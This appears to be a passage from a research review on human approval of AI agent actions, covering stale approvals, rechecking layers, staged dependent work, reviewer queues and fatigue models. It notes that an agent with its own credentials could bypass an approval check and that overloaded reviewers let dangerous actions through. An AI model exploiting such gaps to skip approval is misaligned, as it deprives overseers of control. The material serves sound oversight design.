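In the sensor network, an action is acceptable while no more than 10% of data packets are lost. If the loss is 4% and has recently changed by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts about six steps. If the approval is eight steps old, the system rejects it and uses a safe fallback. With this check, the share of stale approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%, though some of the improvement may have come from rejecting approvals that were still good.

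A fixed expiry time would suit some of these systems much better than others. In one, the verdict had changed for 16.5% of proposed actions after one step and 32.7% after eight. In two others, it had changed for nearly half after a single step, and waiting longer made little difference. (These figures also include actions that became acceptable.)

Another solution is to check the action again just before it runs. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and permits, denies or defers each action. A deferred action waits for a person. If the person approves it, Faramesh adds the approval to its record of the current situation and evaluates the action again before it can run. For example, if head office froze all website changes at two o'clock, an approval at three would no longer be enough. A permit can also expire, after which Faramesh must evaluate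 the action again, and an operator can revoke a permit before it is used.

Fatmi tested the software but not the people or the rules. In one test, 64 processes submitted a million copies of the same request, and none ran twice. Rechecking would preserve the shop's closure only if Faramesh has a record of the closure and a rule against overwriting newer edits.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on changes to the action itself after approval. Its design stores each approval with a digital fingerprint of what the reviewer approved. Just before the action runs, a separate component checks that the fingerprint still matches, and any change voids the approval. Only this component holds the password or key needed for the action, because an agent with its own access could skip the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude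 Code and Cursor typically run commands where they can access the user's credentials.

Voiding an approval after every change would create needless reviews. If one shop gets a new phone number, head office shouldn't have to approve 40 sets of opening hours again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes ATR, an earlier system for distinguishing changes that conflict with a decision from those that only produce a new version of the data. ATR rechecks selectively so that safe actions can go ahead.

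### When later work depends on a refused action

While the agent waits for head office to approve the new opening hours, it might email customers about them and order new door signs. If head office refuses the change, the emails and signs will be wrong. Pan and Hou suggest that the agent work on other tasks while it waits, but they don't describe a way to ensure that those tasks don't depend on the answer.

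The strictest solution is to allow only work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as the staff rota. This is safe, but the agent will eventually run out of such work. With reversible staging, the agent can continue with dependent work but can't put it into effect, so the emails stay as drafts and the signs stay in the shopping basket. If the answer is no, the agent discards the drafts along with the refused change. The YoloFS staging system by Zhong and colleagues applies the same idea to files.

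How much work this wastes depends on how often people refuse. If an agent does an hour of dependent work per request and people refuse 3% of requests, as Claude Code's users do with permission prompts, the average waste is under two minutes. Those users reject 39% of plans, and at that rate the average waste is 23 minutes. The risk also grows when pending requests depend on each other. If ten requests each depend on the one before, and each has a 97% chance of approval, there is a 26% chance that at least one will be refused and invalidate everything after it.

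Later work can also go wrong if an approved action doesn't do what the person expected. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), compares the changes an action made with the changes a person approved, and lets later work continue only if they match. On 12 business tasks, it accepted every correct run and caught the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and deliberately introduced fault.

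Staging doesn't suit every action. If an agent needs a supplier's quote to continue, for example, staging the request only delays the reply. Staged work can also go out of date while it waits, just as an approval can. Reviewers may also find it harder to refuse a change when the agent has already built hours of work on it.

### More requests than one person can review

A blocking prompt limits how many requests one agent can produce, because the agent can't send another until somebody answers. Without that limit, requests can pile up. Suppose ten agents each make 20 requests an hour and one person reviews all 200. The table uses the median decision times from Hossain and colleagues' experiment with different approval displays:

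| | Bare prompt | Ledger with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request | 16.3 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Reviewing needed for 200 requests | 54 minutes | 111 minutes |
| Most requests one person can review in an hour | 220 | 108 |

With the bare prompt, the reviewer can just keep up but has less than six minutes an hour for anything else. With the ledger, which led to far fewer unsafe approvals, an hour of requests takes nearly two hours to review. The backlog grows by about 92 requests an hour and reaches about 730 after an eight-hour day. Clearing it would take almost seven more hours.

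These calculations use the medians reported for the experiment, but total time depends on the mean. Mean decision times are usually higher than medians because a few decisions take very long, so the true workload would probably be heavier.

Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, connects the number of open requests to how long they stay open:

L = λW

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of open requests, λ is the average number that arrive per hour, and W is the average time in hours from a request's arrival to its answer. If 200 requests arrive per hour and each stays open for half an hour on average, about 100 are open at any time. The law holds whatever order the reviewer takes requests in, as long as the queue doesn't keep growing.

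Removing a deadline doesn't change the arrival rate, the time each review takes, or the time the reviewer has. In the ledger example, a deadline would leave nearly half of the requests to the silence rule. Without one, the system wouldn't settle any request before someone had read it, but the same requests would join the backlog, and L and W would both keep rising.

Even a reviewer who can keep up on average may fall behind, because requests tend to arrive in bursts. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and variable review times, the average time to an answer is

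W = s / (1 − u)

where s is the average review time and u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. At 16.3 seconds per request and 200 requests an hour, u is about 91% and W is just under three minutes. At 220 requests an hour, u is 99.6% and W eventually reaches about 70 minutes. A 10% increase in requests has made the wait more than 20 times as long.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting. If the load is too high, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This partly restores blocking, but agents stop when the reviewer is overloaded rather than at every request.

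People who review an agent's past conversations can limit their work more easily than people who approve its actions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a three-month study in which reviewers had 2,493 interactions to oversee. They skipped most of them and chose ones they could examine properly in the time available. An approver who skips requests either leaves actions undone or lets them run unreviewed.

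### Four ways to interrupt someone

A person who reviews requests alongside other work also needs to know when to look at them. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested this with 36 people playing a video game. Players moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building, and each jumper had to bounce three times at different places to reach safety. The interruptions were small puzzles in which players matched shapes by form or colour. The puzzles covered the game while it kept running.

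Each player tried four methods of interruption. With immediate interruption, each puzzle appeared as soon as it arose. With negotiated interruption, the screen flashed briefly and the player chose when to open the puzzle. With mediated interruption, the software tried to hold puzzles until there were few jumpers on the screen. With scheduled interruption, any waiting puzzles appeared together every 25 seconds.

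Players saved the most jumpers when they could choose when to do the puzzles, but they left more puzzles unfinished and took longer to get to them than with immediate interruption. Immediate interruption got puzzles done fastest but produced the most wrong answers. McFarlane concluded that negotiation, which lets people choose when to handle an interruption, is the best method overall unless small delays matter.

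For approvals, the accuracy of the puzzle answers matters more than the game score, and the case for negotiation is weaker on accuracy. Players gave fewer wrong answers with negotiation partly because they attempted fewer puzzles. The share of attempted puzzles they got wrong was significantly lower than with immediate interruption only when the puzzles came on a schedule.

Scheduled interruption did worst in the game, probably because about seven puzzles arrived together and hid the jumpers while players worked through them. A developer can usually pause an email without harm, so fixed review times may be much less disruptive in desk work. McFarlane also noticed that some players who opened the puzzles felt they had to finish every one in the queue. A long list of approvals could create the same pressure and encourage people to clear it quickly, but he didn't test this.

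Of the 36 players, 17 liked negotiation best, while the others were split among the remaining methods. Nine had negotiation as their second choice.

### Models of limited attention and fatigue

Two models from 2026 address when agents should use a person's attention. Neither was tested on human subjects.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that each lack a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. An agent can search old records for it, ask the one person they all share, or continue with work that doesn't need it. Each failed search makes the next less promising. If p is the chance that the records contain the answer and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

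q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

With p and α both at 50%, the chance of success falls from 25% for the first search to 17% for the second and 10% for the third, so at some point it is better to ask than to search again.

The researchers found that an agent with plenty of other work can benefit from asking sooner, because the person may answer while the agent is busy. They also found that the best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so agents can't set priorities independently. Their method for coordinating the questions reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% in simulations, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

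The model covers requests for information and assumes every answer is correct. An approver can make mistakes, so a method that gets answers sooner could also get more wrong ones. An agent can find permission by searching old records only if an earlier approval or a rule covers the action.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer who makes mistakes. Software gives each of 125 possible agent actions a risk score and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the catch rate would be 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

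With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending all 125 actions for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some of them then ran without review. Doubling the capacity to 50 lowered the share let through to 39% when the software sent every action, and to 22% at best, when it sent 72% of them.

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue. A reviewer who didn't tire would always do better with more actions to check. The numbers also come from a hand-picked set in which two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. The reviewer in the model starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The modeled reviewer never recovers from fatigue, so the model can't show whether people would do better by spreading reviews over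 a day, which is one of the main reasons to let requests wait.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared blocking and non-blocking approval of the same agent actions and measured how many unsafe ones people approved. Hossain and colleagues measured unsafe approvals but varied the evidence on the screen. Yan measured approved overreach but varied who or what decided which actions needed a prompt. McFarlane varied the interruptions but used puzzles unrelated to safety.

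A direct test would need to separate pausing the agent from interrupting the person. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups, varying whether the agent pauses or continues and whether the request pops up or waits in a list. Everyone would have the same separate task to do and would review the same agent actions with the same evidence, including safe actions and unsafe ones planted by the researchers. The pop-up and list groups would also need to receive the same number of requests, or the comparison would mix the effects of timing and workload.

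If each person saw one seeded action, the experiment would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% in one group to 25% in the other. The researchers would also need to record false denials, unanswered requests and reading time. Otherwise, people who used the list could appear more careful only because they left difficult requests unanswered.
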